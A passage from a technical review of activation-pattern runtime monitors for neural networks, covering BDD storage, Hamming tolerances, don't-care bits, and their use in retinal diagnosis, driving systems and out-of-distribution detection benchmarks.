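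This is less surprising than it sounds, because the monitored layer feeds directly into the outputs, so images with the same pattern will usually get the same answer. If the database contains only correctly classified training images, the label attached to a pattern is also the answer that the network gave in training. When the network's answer for a new image matches that label, the match shows that the network is consistent, but the answer can still be wrong.

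The most worrying group for the doctor is the 318 diseased eyes that the network classified as healthy and whose patterns were stored only under NonDR. The network's average confidence on them was 0.87. The retrieval function would have shown photographs of healthy eyes beside each of these diseased ones, as support for the wrong answer. The comparison might still have helped a careful doctor notice a lesion that the healthy eyes lack. But the doctor's review would hardly be independent, because the network under review selects the photographs used to check it.

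Retrieval is probably most useful for the 122 ambiguous images, if the program shows matches from both classes. The doctor would then see diseased and healthy eyes side by side and know that the pattern doesn't determine the diagnosis. Exact matching can't rank the results, because every training image with the same pattern is at distance zero, and the paper doesn't explain how the application chooses among them.

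Sahu and colleagues report no trial with doctors. A useful trial would have doctors judge the same photographs with and without the retrieved images, and would include many that the network misclassified with high confidence. Pfeifer described the application as a prototype and said the project had not analysed the regulatory requirements for a medical device.

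## Driving systems: front-car selection and a laboratory race track

A false alarm may make a car brake, whereas a doctor can ignore one on a retinal photograph. A driving system also processes several images a second, so false alarms soon add up even at a low rate.

### Choosing the car to follow

In the highway system of the 2018 paper, one module draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image and another finds the lane. A small neural network uses the boxes and the lane information to pick the front car. It outputs the number of that car's box, or a special class, "#", if no vehicle counts as the front car. In their toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues describe a similar system for adaptive cruise control, whose selection network accepts up to ten boxes.

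A monitor for this system would check a ReLU layer of the selection network. With ten slots, it would need eleven stored sets, one for each slot and one for "#". It might flag an unusual arrangement of vehicles or a lane boundary in an implausible place.

The monitor could not detect a car that the first module had missed. The selection network never receives the image, so a missed car on an otherwise empty road gives it the same input as a road with no car. The activation pattern is also the same, and the monitor accepts the answer "#".

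Detecting a missed object requires a second source of information. In *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, Esen and Liao (2023) describe FuzzOD, a monitor for a simulated car that parks itself. FuzzOD compares the detected objects with separate estimates of depth and motion. When they put an animal in the car park, the object detector usually failed to recognise it, because its training data contained no animals. FuzzOD raised the risk level, and another component stopped the car. Esen and Liao give no detection or false-alarm rates either, but their design addresses an error that a pattern monitor on the selection network can't detect.

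Cheng and colleagues write that they tried their monitor on the front-car system, but they report results only for the digits and the traffic signs. For the front-car system, they don't give the monitored layer, the tolerance or the number of flags. The monitoring examples in the public toolkit are also only for digits and signs.

The toolkit includes an example for the selection network, but it uses formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input in a given range. The property is that the network never picks an empty slot, such as box 9 when there are only eight vehicles. This is easy to write as a formula, and a line of ordinary code could also check it while the car is driving. There is no such formula for whether box 3 really is the car ahead, which is why the monitor compares new decisions with training data.

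### The monitor's place in a safety argument

The toolkit, nn-dependability-kit, organises its methods in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a safety claim into smaller goals and attaches evidence to each. The main claim is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software have no faults. Cheng and colleagues divide this claim into four phases: data preparation, training and validation, testing and generalisation, and operation. They offer the activation-pattern monitor as the evidence for the operation phase.

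The evidence for the earlier phases is meant to reduce what the monitor has to detect. For data preparation, the toolkit measures how well the data cover combinations of driving conditions. In one example, five categories (weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface) give 72 possible combinations, and six photographs from a German highway cover only 8.3% of them. Covering every pair of conditions from different categories, such as rain with night, is a more achievable target. The six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs. Data that cover all 57 can still miss a combination of three conditions, which a monitor might then flag on the road.

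The monitor is weaker evidence than its position in the diagram suggests. The goal for operation is a warning whenever nothing similar in the training data supports a decision, and the soundness guarantee meets that goal at any tolerance. But the toolkit paper sets no minimum share of errors the monitor must catch, and on the digits a monitor with γ = 2 missed 84% of the errors. An engineer using this argument would have to add a measured catch rate and describe what the car does after a warning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram may be incomplete and offer it as a basis for extensions.

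### What Audi used

According to the toolkit paper, a proprietary version of nn-dependability-kit helped to understand and improve a level-3 highway driving component from Audi. Level 3 means that the car drives itself under certain conditions but a person must take over on request. The statement is about the toolkit as a whole and doesn't mention the monitor. fortiss' *Software nn-dependabilit-kit* page is similarly general and lists autonomous driving, medical images and space navigation as areas of use.

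In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a variant of the toolkit to verify an Audi network that computes the next waypoint, the point the car should head for. To make the proofs feasible, they assumed that each neuron in a late layer stays within the range of values seen in training. They proved, for example, that the network can't suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight there.

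The proofs hold only within the recorded ranges, so a monitor has to compare neuron values with a minimum and a maximum while the car drives. This needs neither on/off patterns nor a BDD. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, whose work received funding from the project "Audi Verifiable AI", also monitored neuron values, using a Gaussian model for each neuron. None of these works reports a BDD monitor in an Audi car.

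In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the late-layer neurons whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, and it did little better than chance. They suggest that the network discards information it doesn't need for the waypoint. On/off bits contain less information than the exact values, so a pattern monitor on the same neurons would probably miss an unusual vehicle in the next lane.

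### False alarms on a race track

Cheng deployed activation monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that computed waypoints from camera images. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, by Cheng and Yan (2020), describes what may be the same set-up, although neither paper says so. The one-tenth-scale car's network turned a 224-by-224-pixel image into a number $v$ between 0 and 1. The waypoint was at horizontal position $224v$ and a fixed height in the image, so an output of 0.5 sent the car towards the middle of the image.

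The race-track network outputs a waypoint rather than a class, so Cheng's construction stores the patterns of all training images in a single set instead of one set per predicted class. Flag precision as defined for a classifier doesn't apply, because the network can't misclassify an image. Here, a false alarm is a flag raised under the intended operating conditions.

Small changes in lighting were enough to cause such false alarms. Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate that is unacceptable for driving. At ten images a second, which Cheng and colleagues use as a realistic example in their tutorial, 1% works out to six false alarms a minute.

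### Don't-care bits instead of a uniform tolerance

Cheng's remedy is to store a don't-care bit for any neuron that a change of up to Δ, in the image or in the output of an earlier layer, could push across the threshold. The program finds each neuron's possible values by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting ranges may be wider than necessary but are never too narrow.

The following layer of four neurons is made up, with a threshold of zero.

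| Neuron | Output for the training image | Possible range | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | - |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 | - |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The image itself has the pattern 1010, but the program stores 1, -, -, 0. As a formula, this is

$$x_1 \land \lnot x_4.$$

The BDD has only two test nodes. If $x_1$ is 0, the monitor rejects the pattern; otherwise it goes straight to $x_4$ and accepts if that bit is 0. The diagram accepts 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. (Cheng's footnote on this example mistakenly names the third and fourth bits as the free ones.)

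A uniform tolerance around 1010 accepts a different set. The table compares them; all figures are calculations.

| Stored set | Accepted patterns, out of 16 | Accepts 1100? | Accepts 0010? | Test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, -, -, 0 | 4 | yes | no | 2 |
| 1010 with γ = 1 | 5 | no | yes | 6 |
| 1010 with γ = 2 | 11 | yes | yes | 6 |

Pattern 1100 differs from the recorded one in two bits, but a slight change could switch both of those neurons. Pattern 0010 differs in only one bit, but the neuron for that bit would have to fall from 2.0 to zero. With γ = 1, the monitor wrongly rejects 1100 and wrongly accepts 0010. Raising γ to 2 makes it accept 1100, but also most other patterns.

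Don't-care bits also guarantee that, if the program applies the perturbation to the image, the monitor never flags an image that is within Δ of some training image at every pixel. Uniformly dimming a training image of the track by less than Δ therefore doesn't trigger an alarm. A tolerance γ doesn't guarantee this, since the same dimming might flip more than γ borderline bits. False alarms remain possible for ordinary images that are farther than Δ from every training image.

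For a single pattern, each don't-care bit removes a node from the diagram. Cheng notes that the BDD avoids the exponential growth of listing every pattern, but this holds only for one stored pattern at a time. Bryant's function of 20 pairs is the union of 20 patterns with 38 don't-care bits each, and its diagram becomes enormous when the bits are badly ordered. Real patterns would probably have far fewer don't-care bits, but an engineer still has to measure the size of the finished diagram.

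Δ must be chosen as carefully as γ. If Δ is so large that every bit in a single training image's pattern becomes a don't-care bit, the monitor accepts every pattern.

### From 0.62% to 0.125%

Cheng measured a false-alarm rate of 0.62% in the best case with ordinary monitors. Building in the perturbation bounds reduced it by 80%, to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that works out to a drop from nearly four false alarms a minute to one every 80 seconds. A car that braked at every alarm would still be unusable at the lower rate.

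Cheng doesn't give the number of test images, so one can't tell how reliable the reduction is. The percentages would fit about 800 images, with five false alarms before the change and one after it, but the test may have been much larger.

As with a larger γ, the new stored set contains the old one, so neither false alarms nor justified flags can increase on the same images. The effect on detection is therefore the more important result.

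To test detection, Cheng created scenes that the training data did not contain: darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. The ordinary monitor flagged them at a "substantially higher rate" than normal scenes, and the new monitor detected them at roughly the same rate as the ordinary one. The paper gives no detection rates, so both monitors may have missed most of these scenes. A monitor that flagged only 10% of the dark images would still be flagging them at 16 times its false-alarm rate.

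Missing single images may be tolerable, because darkness lasts for many images and one flag could be enough. But Cheng and colleagues warn in their tutorial that a late detection can leave too little room to brake. A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres in a second. The race-track paper doesn't report how long the monitor took to raise its first flag in each scene.

It also doesn't say which type of monitor produced the figures. Cheng describes monitors that store ranges of neuron values, on/off patterns, or several bits per neuron, and the perturbation bounds work with all three. In the possibly related experiment by Cheng and Yan, the monitor recorded minimum and maximum values. The 80% reduction is therefore evidence for building perturbations into a monitor, but not necessarily for don't-care bits in a BDD.

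Some of Cheng's monitors raised no false alarms at all, but they hardly ever warned about anything else either.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report both false-alarm and detection rates for a monitor on real driving data. The monitor checks whether a network that detects road users in laser scans has missed at least one in a corridor ahead of the car. It uses summary statistics of neuron outputs over four successive scans instead of on/off patterns. To catch 95% of the scans with a missed road user, it had to flag 75.9% of the scans without one, and to catch half, it had to flag 23.9%.

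About 15% of the test scans contained a miss. At the 95% setting, by calculation, only about 18% of the flagged scans did, so a flag barely raised the probability of a miss. These rates aren't directly comparable with Cheng's, because a single missed pedestrian on an ordinary street is much harder to notice than a dark race track. Yatbaz and colleagues also found that the early and middle layers they tested carried a stronger signal than the latest one, so layers close to the output may be the wrong ones to monitor, at least for missed objects.

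## Image benchmarks: storing patterns as arrays

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling objected in *Outside the Box* (2019) that BDD operations restrict the 2018 method to layers with few neurons. The digit monitor covered 40 neurons and the stop-sign monitor 21, whereas VGG-16, a common image network, has fully connected layers of 4,096. Their own monitor groups the training images of each class into clusters and, instead of bits, stores the smallest and largest output of every neuron in each cluster, so its size grows only in proportion to the size of the layer.

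The objection is strongest when the monitor tolerates differences. Exact matching needs about $d \cdot N$ nodes in the worst case, so 5,000 patterns over 512 neurons need at most about 2.6 million nodes (5,000 × 512), which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. But each round of enlargement takes 512 quantifications over the whole diagram, and the intermediate diagrams are not guaranteed to stay small.

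One response is to monitor fewer neurons. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects error detection on CIFAR-10. They chose neurons with the gradient rule, adding up the absolute derivatives over many training images. Their monitor caught 21.7% of the network's errors on familiar images when it used all neurons in the layer, and 19.6% when it used the most influential quarter. Across all eleven kinds of input they tested, the average fell from 23.4% to 21.1% (calculations). Some of these differences are probably noise, because the monitor did worse with 75% of the neurons than with 25% on eight of the eleven. The monitor also stores ranges of values, so the result only indirectly supports dropping neurons from a BDD.

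Another option is to shrink the diagram by reordering the bits or using a more compact storage format. *XBDD* (2026) describes a BDD format that took less memory than CUDD, an established BDD library, on every circuit tested. In one case it needed only 39% of the memory and was also faster, though on two small circuits construction took about 40% longer. Savings of this size can help when a diagram is only slightly too large for memory. If the diagram doubles with every two extra neurons, as in Bryant's badly ordered example, cutting memory to 39% makes room for only two or three more neurons (our calculation).

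### Turning a convolutional layer into bits

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) stopped using the binary decision diagram in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, and presented their detector at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023. They believe the 2018 method doesn't scale to any modern network architecture, but they didn't include it in their experiments, so they didn't measure how slow it is.

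Olber and colleagues also wanted to monitor convolutional layers, which earlier monitors had not covered. In such a layer, the outputs of one filter at all positions in the image form a channel. One layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels of 28 by 28 outputs, which multiplies out to 401,408 values. Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its average or maximum, leaving 512 values. The reduction also helps because, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, monitoring every position separately makes a detector too sensitive to where an object is in the image.

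After this pooling step, zero is a poor threshold. The maximum of a ReLU channel is zero only if the filter responds nowhere in the image, so nearly every bit could be 1. Olber and colleagues instead use a percentile threshold, setting the smallest $p$ percent of the pooled values to 0 and the remaining positive values to 1.

The following layer is made up. It has four channels with four positions each, and $p$ is 50.

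| Channel | Outputs | Maximum | Average | Bit: maximum, threshold zero | Bit: maximum, percentile | Bit: average, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 2.0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Channel A responds strongly to one small detail, so it counts under the maximum but not under the average. Channel B responds weakly everywhere, so it counts only under the average. Olber and colleagues recommend the maximum as the default.

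The published formula is ambiguous about the percentile. It seems to compare each channel with its own values over a dataset, while the text and the conference slides compare the channels of a single image with one another, as in the table. On the second reading, a bit shows only whether a filter responded more strongly than most others, so doubling every value leaves the pattern unchanged. With 512 channels and $p$ = 90, only about 51 bits can be 1, so two patterns can differ in at most about 102 positions.

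Olber and colleagues justify using bits by noting that if a ReLU neuron is off for an image, that image doesn't change the neuron's weights during training. This doesn't show that the strength of an active neuron is irrelevant, and it concerns a threshold of zero, which their method replaces.

Pooling also discards information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that familiar images are more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a few very strong responses within a channel. Their detector uses this difference, which is lost when each channel becomes a single bit.

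### From distances to a verdict

The detector keeps the training patterns as rows of an array. To compare two patterns, it applies XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and counts the ones. For 10110 and 11100, XOR gives 01010, so the Hamming distance is 2. A graphics processor (GPU) can do this for many rows at once. The smallest distance is the image's score for that layer. According to the slides, the search covers only the patterns of the predicted class, as in the 2018 monitor.

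The detector flags an image as out-of-distribution if its score exceeds a limit τ, which plays the same role as the tolerance γ. To choose τ, Olber and colleagues compute distances for familiar images and for a set of unfamiliar ones, then find the cut that leaves as little spread as possible on each side. For the familiar images they ignore each image's own row, since every distance would otherwise be zero. Anyone building this detector has to guess in advance what unfamiliar images might look like, whereas the 2018 monitor needs only labelled validation data to set its tolerance.

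In the supplementary material (2023), Olber and colleagues show how much the choice of $p$ matters for one layer of a VGG-16 trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. No one setting was good at separating clothing from both handwritten digits and random noise. With $p$ = 30, accuracy was 83% for digits and 67% for noise. With $p$ = 90, it was 64% and 79%.

Their answer is to search over percentiles and pooling types for each layer, then combine the $k$ layers that do best on the unfamiliar tuning images. One way of combining them takes a majority vote. The other adds up how far each layer's distance lies above or below its own limit, after scaling:

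$$\text{score} = \sum_{l} \left(d_l^{\text{scaled}} - \tau_l^{\text{scaled}}\right).$$

With a single-layer array, as with a BDD, a flag guarantees that no stored pattern is within the distance limit. A flag from the combined score gives a weaker guarantee, because a large distance in one layer can outweigh an exact match in another.

### The results of 2023

Olber and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image network. Each of the 308 runs took familiar images from one dataset, unfamiliar images for tuning from a second, and unfamiliar images for the test from a third. This is stricter than tuning and testing on the same unfamiliar dataset. The paper lists seven datasets, which can form only 210 such triples (7 × 6 × 5). The slides add two sets of artificial noise, so the averages probably include those.

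The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The closest competing methods were Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's neuron outputs lie from the average of the nearest class, accounting for how the outputs vary together. ODIN adjusts the image and the softmax formula to make confidence more informative. These are the published AUROC values for VGG-16.

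| Familiar images | Activation patterns | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.9808 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9836 | 0.9863 | 0.8883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8359 | 0.8872 | 0.9152 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7720 | 0.6816 | 0.7841 |
| STL-10 | 0.9520 | 0.9104 | 0.8913 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.9289 | 0.8434 | 0.7494 |
| All runs | 0.9137 | 0.8836 | 0.8650 |

Olber and colleagues report an overall lead of 3.4% in relative terms, or three percentage points. Most of it comes from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and both rivals did better on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50 the pattern detector still had the best average, but it barely led ODIN (0.8567 against 0.8561) and beat all the other detectors only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

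These leads are probably slightly overstated. For each network, Olber and colleagues tried 16 combinations of layer count, voting rule and tuning criterion, and took two of the strongest into the final comparison. They evaluated all 16 on the same tests used in that comparison, while the other detectors ran with the settings from their original papers. On VGG-16, only two of the 16 combinations were more accurate than Mahalanobis distance, which reached 82.29%. On ResNet-50, seven of the 16 beat its 78.92% (counts taken from the published accuracies). Overall, the binary patterns were competitive with the best detectors of the time, which is still surprising for a method that discards the strength of every response.

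These tests count a misclassified but familiar image as one to accept, so they don't measure how well the detector catches errors, and their figures can't be compared with the flag precision of the digit and stop-sign monitors.

### Later comparisons

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports beating 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its score combines a neuron's output with its influence on the decision, so it uses information that a single bit per neuron leaves out. In the paper's CIFAR-100 comparison, Mahalanobis distance, which came second on VGG-16 in 2023, averaged an AUROC of 0.694, below the 0.778 of plain softmax confidence.

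The ranking changes again on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested detectors on these using a precision score out of 100. For the images least like the training data, an ensemble version of Mahalanobis distance averaged 93.75 on one benchmark, while the ordinary version averaged 14.49. Detectors built on the same basic idea can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on the images and the details, so a three-point lead in one set of experiments is weak evidence that a detector is better. An independent rerun of the pattern detector on the newer benchmarks would be more informative, but none seems to have been published.

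### What each kind of storage costs

The table compares storage for $N$ patterns of $d$ bits.

| | BDD | Array | Hash table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | one "or" per pattern, then $d$ quantifications per round of enlargement | copy the patterns | insert the patterns |
| Memory | depends on shared structure and bit order | $d \cdot N$ bits | $d \cdot N$ bits plus overhead |
| Lookup | at most $d$ steps at any γ | up to $N$ comparisons | one lookup |
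| Answer | yes or no at the chosen γ | the distance | yes or no at γ = 0 |
| Changing γ later | enlarge or rebuild the diagram | change one number | not possible directly |

The array's memory use and lookup work are easy to calculate in advance. A 512-bit pattern takes 64 bytes, so 50,000 patterns take 3.2 megabytes. If a tenth of them belong to the predicted class, one lookup needs 40,000 XOR operations on 64-bit words and as many bit counts. A BDD lookup would need at most 512 steps, but it has to take them in sequence because each node determines the next, while the array's comparisons can run in parallel.

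A BDD takes less memory than an array only if the patterns have a lot in common. In the worst case, it has nearly one node for every stored bit, and each node has to record which bit it tests and where its two branches lead.

Olber and colleagues' detector took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, using a GPU from 2017. A softmax threshold took 2 and 7 milliseconds, and Mahalanobis distance took 217 and 86. The detector would easily keep up with a camera that delivers ten images a second if the car had a similar processor available.

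Searching an array of stored patterns adds little computation, even for a network as small as the 2018 digit classifier. Each 40-bit pattern fits in one machine word, so scanning the roughly 6,000 patterns for a digit takes about 6,000 XOR operations. The first convolutional layer alone performs 576,000 multiplications per image, if its filters stay within the image border (calculations). An array would have worked for this network and would have given the distance directly, which was a good guide to the error rate on those digits.

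An array also records which training image produced each row. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses Hamming distance to rank training examples by how similar their patterns are to a new input's. In the retinal application, such a ranking would have let the program show the doctor the closest cases first, even when no pattern matched exactly.

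With γ = 0, a hash table is enough, as for the retinal monitor, which accepted only exact matches. Adding tolerance by brute force quickly becomes impractical because a 512-bit pattern has 131,328 neighbours within two bits (calculated), more than the number of stored patterns in many datasets. For small tolerances, a better method is to cut every pattern into γ + 1 blocks and build one hash table per block. Two patterns that differ in at most γ bits must match exactly on at least one block, so the tables find every candidate, and XOR then gives the exact distances. This method works badly if many neurons never change state, as in the retinal network, because a block full of constant bits matches almost every pattern.

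For a few neurons, a complete table is simpler still. *GateWatch* (2026), a monitor for language models, reads thresholded neuron outputs in a similar way, though it doesn't store training patterns. With up to six bits, there are at most 64 possible patterns, so the answers for all of them fit in a single 64-bit number, and each pattern gives the position of its answer.

When the training set is too large to scan, Olber and colleagues suggest search structures such as ball trees, which rule out whole groups of patterns at once, or approximate search based on hashing. They don't discuss the risk that approximate search misses a stored pattern that is close enough. Because of this risk, a flag no longer proves that no such pattern exists.

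Storing clusters is a compromise between storing every pattern and storing one summary per class. For fully connected ReLU networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues group training images by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, then store ranges of neuron values for each cluster. Their score counts how many values fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster. If the method were applied to bits instead of values, each range would be always 0, always 1, or either, so each cluster would become one pattern with don't-care bits. The score would then be the Hamming distance to the nearest such pattern, and storage would grow with the number of clusters instead of the number of training images.

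### Recent measurements of BDD lookup

Henzinger returned to BDDs six years after the objection. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that warns when a classifier gives very different answers to two similar inputs. Clemont searches all past inputs for close neighbours, and one of its search methods uses a BDD. This BDD stores discretised inputs rather than neuron patterns. For example, a person's age is rounded down to a whole year.

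Clemont divides every input feature into intervals as wide as the largest allowed difference, ε. A new input can then be close only to past inputs in the same or adjacent intervals. One BDD records which combinations of intervals have occurred, and another encodes which combinations are adjacent. If a search of the BDDs turns up a possible neighbour, Clemont compares the actual feature values.

On a physics dataset with 10.5 million entries, the BDD was the fastest method with few features and a large ε. If the features run from 0 to 1, the calculated requirement is about 60 bits for the test with 12 features and ε = 0.05, and about 168 bits for the test with 24 features and ε = 0.01. On images, the BDD became the slowest method as the number of pixels grew, which agrees with the 2019 objection about large layers.

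Plain scanning was faster than every alternative when there was less data, as in all the standard robustness and fairness benchmarks, which had at most tens of thousands of entries. On a set of 48,800 personal records, the BDD took 5.38 milliseconds per input, compared with 1.21 for a k-d tree, a structure that repeatedly splits the data in two. Many image datasets have a similar number of training images, so this result favours storing their patterns as arrays.

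The timings don't transfer directly to a neuron monitor, and they may overstate how long it would take. Clemont adds each new input to its diagram while it runs and often has to check candidates afterwards. A neuron monitor builds its diagram once, before the car drives, and the enlarged set already gives the exact answer.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because its diagrams are also finished before use. They store the decision tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On several embedded processors, neural networks trained to imitate the tables took 10 to 100 times as long as the BDDs on average, and their running times varied much more. The original tables didn't fit in memory. Predictable timing is useful in a vehicle without a spare GPU, where an engineer has to show that the warning always arrives in time.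 However, the experiment didn't include an array scan, and collision-avoidance tables are far more regular than neuron patterns are likely to be.

Eight years after the 2018 proposal, no one seems to have published the node count, memory use or construction time of a BDD filled with real neuron patterns. An easy first step would be to build the digit monitor's diagrams for γ = 0, 1 and 2, count the nodes, and time the lookups against a scan of the same patterns.

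## Finding patterns that training never produced

A program can use an array of stored patterns to measure how far a new pattern is from the recorded ones, but the array doesn't help much in finding the missing ones. With 40 neurons, the program would have to check about a trillion candidates. A BDD represents the whole set as one formula, so a program can compute all the missing patterns at once.

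The patterns that training never produced form the complement of the recorded set. The program finds this complement by swapping the labels of the "accept" and "reject" leaves, which according to Bryant takes time at most proportional to the size of the diagram. The truck monitor built by hand recorded 011, 101 and 111. After the swap, its diagram accepts the other five patterns and still has three test nodes.

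A program can also subtract one set from another, because "in A but not in B" is the formula

$$A \setminus B = A \land \lnot B.$$

Subtraction has the same time limit as "or". With γ = 1, the truck monitor accepts seven patterns. Subtracting the three recorded ones leaves 001, 010, 100 and 110, which the monitor accepts only because of its tolerance. One of them, 100, is the pattern of the bus that the network mistook for a truck, so these leftover patterns would be good cases to test. When there are too many to print, the program can count them or read one off by following any path to "accept". *BDD(3)* (1993), the manual of an early BDD library, lists functions for both.

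### Empty corners in a monitor

*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses these operations to find weak spots in monitors that store ranges of neuron values. The simplest such monitor stores one range per neuron, so the region it accepts is a rectangle for two neurons and a box for more.

The monitor checks each neuron separately, so it accepts a very low value of one neuron together with a very high value of another, even if no training image combined them. The network then has to extrapolate, and the monitor gives no warning.

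The search concentrates on the corners of the box, where every neuron is close to one end of its range. A corner is "supported" if at least one training image falls into it. A box over 40 neurons has $2^{40}$ corners, about 1.1 trillion, and 60,000 training images can support at most 60,000 of them. Almost every corner is therefore unsupported, and an engineer must choose which to test first. Cheng and colleagues start with those far from all training data. They measure the distance as Hamming distance, which requires a suitable code for the neuron values.

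### Codes with more than one bit per neuron

Cheng's paper on the race-track monitor uses two bits and three thresholds, $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$, to distinguish four intervals of a neuron's values, while the 2022 search needs three bits for four intervals.

| Interval | Value in the two-bit code | Two-bit code | Three-bit code of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to $c_1$ | 00 | 000 |
| 1 | between $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 01 | 001 |
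| 2 | from $c_2$ to $c_3$ | 10 | 011 |
| 3 | above $c_3$ | 11 | 111 |

The two-bit code works well for exact matching but not with a Hamming tolerance, because 01 and 10 represent neighbouring intervals but differ in both bits. If a monitor has stored 01 for a neuron and tolerates one changed bit, it accepts 00 and 11 but rejects 10, even though 10 is only one interval above 01 and 11 is two above.

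Assigning the four codes differently can't fix this, because the lowest and highest intervals are three steps apart and two-bit codes can differ in at most two places.

The 2022 code uses φ bits to represent φ + 1 intervals. The code for interval $t$ is φ − $t$ zeros followed by $t$ ones. If $s < t$, the codes for intervals $s$ and $t$ both start with φ − $t$ zeros and end with $s$ ones. They differ only in the $t - s$ bits in between, so their Hamming distance is the number of steps between the intervals. Over a whole layer, the distance is the total number of steps across all neurons.

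The three-bit code also suits monitors that allow for small perturbations. If noise could move a neuron from interval 1 to interval 2, the two-bit monitor has to store both 01 and 10, and no single pattern with don't-care bits covers both without also admitting 00 and 11. The three-bit code covers the same two intervals with the pattern 0-1, where the dash is a don't-care bit.

The drawback is a larger number of BDD variables, φ for each neuron. Eight intervals take seven bits per neuron, while ordinary binary numbers would take three. At three bits per neuron, the 40-neuron digit layer needs 120 variables and the 84-neuron traffic-sign layer needs 252. The 2018 paper gives a practical limit of about 200, which the traffic-sign layer would meet at two bits per neuron, with 168 variables. These totals are calculated from the layer sizes. Cheng and colleagues don't report which φ they used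 in their experiments.

### The search on two neurons

Suppose both neurons range from 0 to 10 in training, and a value counts as close to an end of that range if it is within δ = 1 of it. The code 000 then covers values from 0 to 1, 001 covers 1 to 5, 011 covers 5 to 9, and 111 covers 9 to 10. The neuron values below are made up, but they lead to the same two unsupported corners as an example in the 2022 paper.

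| Training image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.6 | 000 000 |
| Q | 10 | 9.8 | 111 111 |
| R | 6.2 | 10 | 011 111 |
| S | 7.5 | 0 | 011 000 |

The program first joins the four codes into one BDD, $T$. It then builds a BDD for the set of all corners, $C$, by requiring the three bits of each neuron to be equal. The corners are 000 000, 000 111, 111 000 and 111 111. Images P and Q support 000 000 and 111 111, which leaves 000 111 and 111 000.

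Next, the program enlarges $T$ by Hamming distance, using the same quantification as the 2018 monitor. After Δ rounds, the enlarged set $T^{\leq\Delta}$ contains every string within Δ bits of a training code. Some of these strings, such as 010 000, don't stand for any interval, but they do no harm because the last step only looks at corners:

$$\text{result} = C \setminus T^{\leq\Delta}.$$

With Δ = 1, the enlarged set contains 111 000, which is one bit away from image S's code. The training code nearest to 000 111 is image R's, which is two bits away, so the search returns only 000 111, the corner where neuron 1 is low and neuron 2 is high. With Δ = 2, the search returns nothing.

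On a real layer, the set of corners is huge but its diagram is small. If the three bits of each neuron stay next to each other in the variable order, the diagram needs five nodes per neuron, so 200 nodes represent all 1.1 trillion corners of the digit layer (calculations). The diagram of the training data could be much larger. The 2022 experiments must have involved building such diagrams, but the paper reports neither their size nor the running time.

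If a monitor uses several boxes, a corner of one box may lie well inside another, so it is not a corner of the region the boxes cover together. Cheng and colleagues run the search on each box separately and then discard such corners.

### Distance in bits is a weak filter

The experiments used corners more than three bits away from all training data, a condition that excludes very few corners. With two bits per neuron, moving a neuron from one end of its range to the other takes two bit flips. An image with 39 neurons at an end and one in the middle is one flip away from two corners and three flips away from another 78. No image can be within three bits of more than 80 corners, so the 60,000 training images exclude at most 4.8 million. More than 99.999% of the 1.1 trillion corners meet the condition (calculations).

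A distance of four bits also doesn't guarantee a large difference in neuron values. If four neurons of a training image each lie just outside the end interval that the corner requires, the codes differ in four bits although the values are almost the same. The difference in values is certain to be large only if a single neuron has to cross several intervals.

### Confidence at the corners

Cheng and colleagues tested the last layer before the output in two networks, one for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. They took 1,000 unsupported corners per network and drew ten random points from each corner. Each point is a list of neuron values, so they could feed it directly into the part of the network after the monitored layer.

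For the digits, points from many of the corners got high softmax confidence. The paper charts the distribution without stating percentages and gives no confidence results for the traffic signs.

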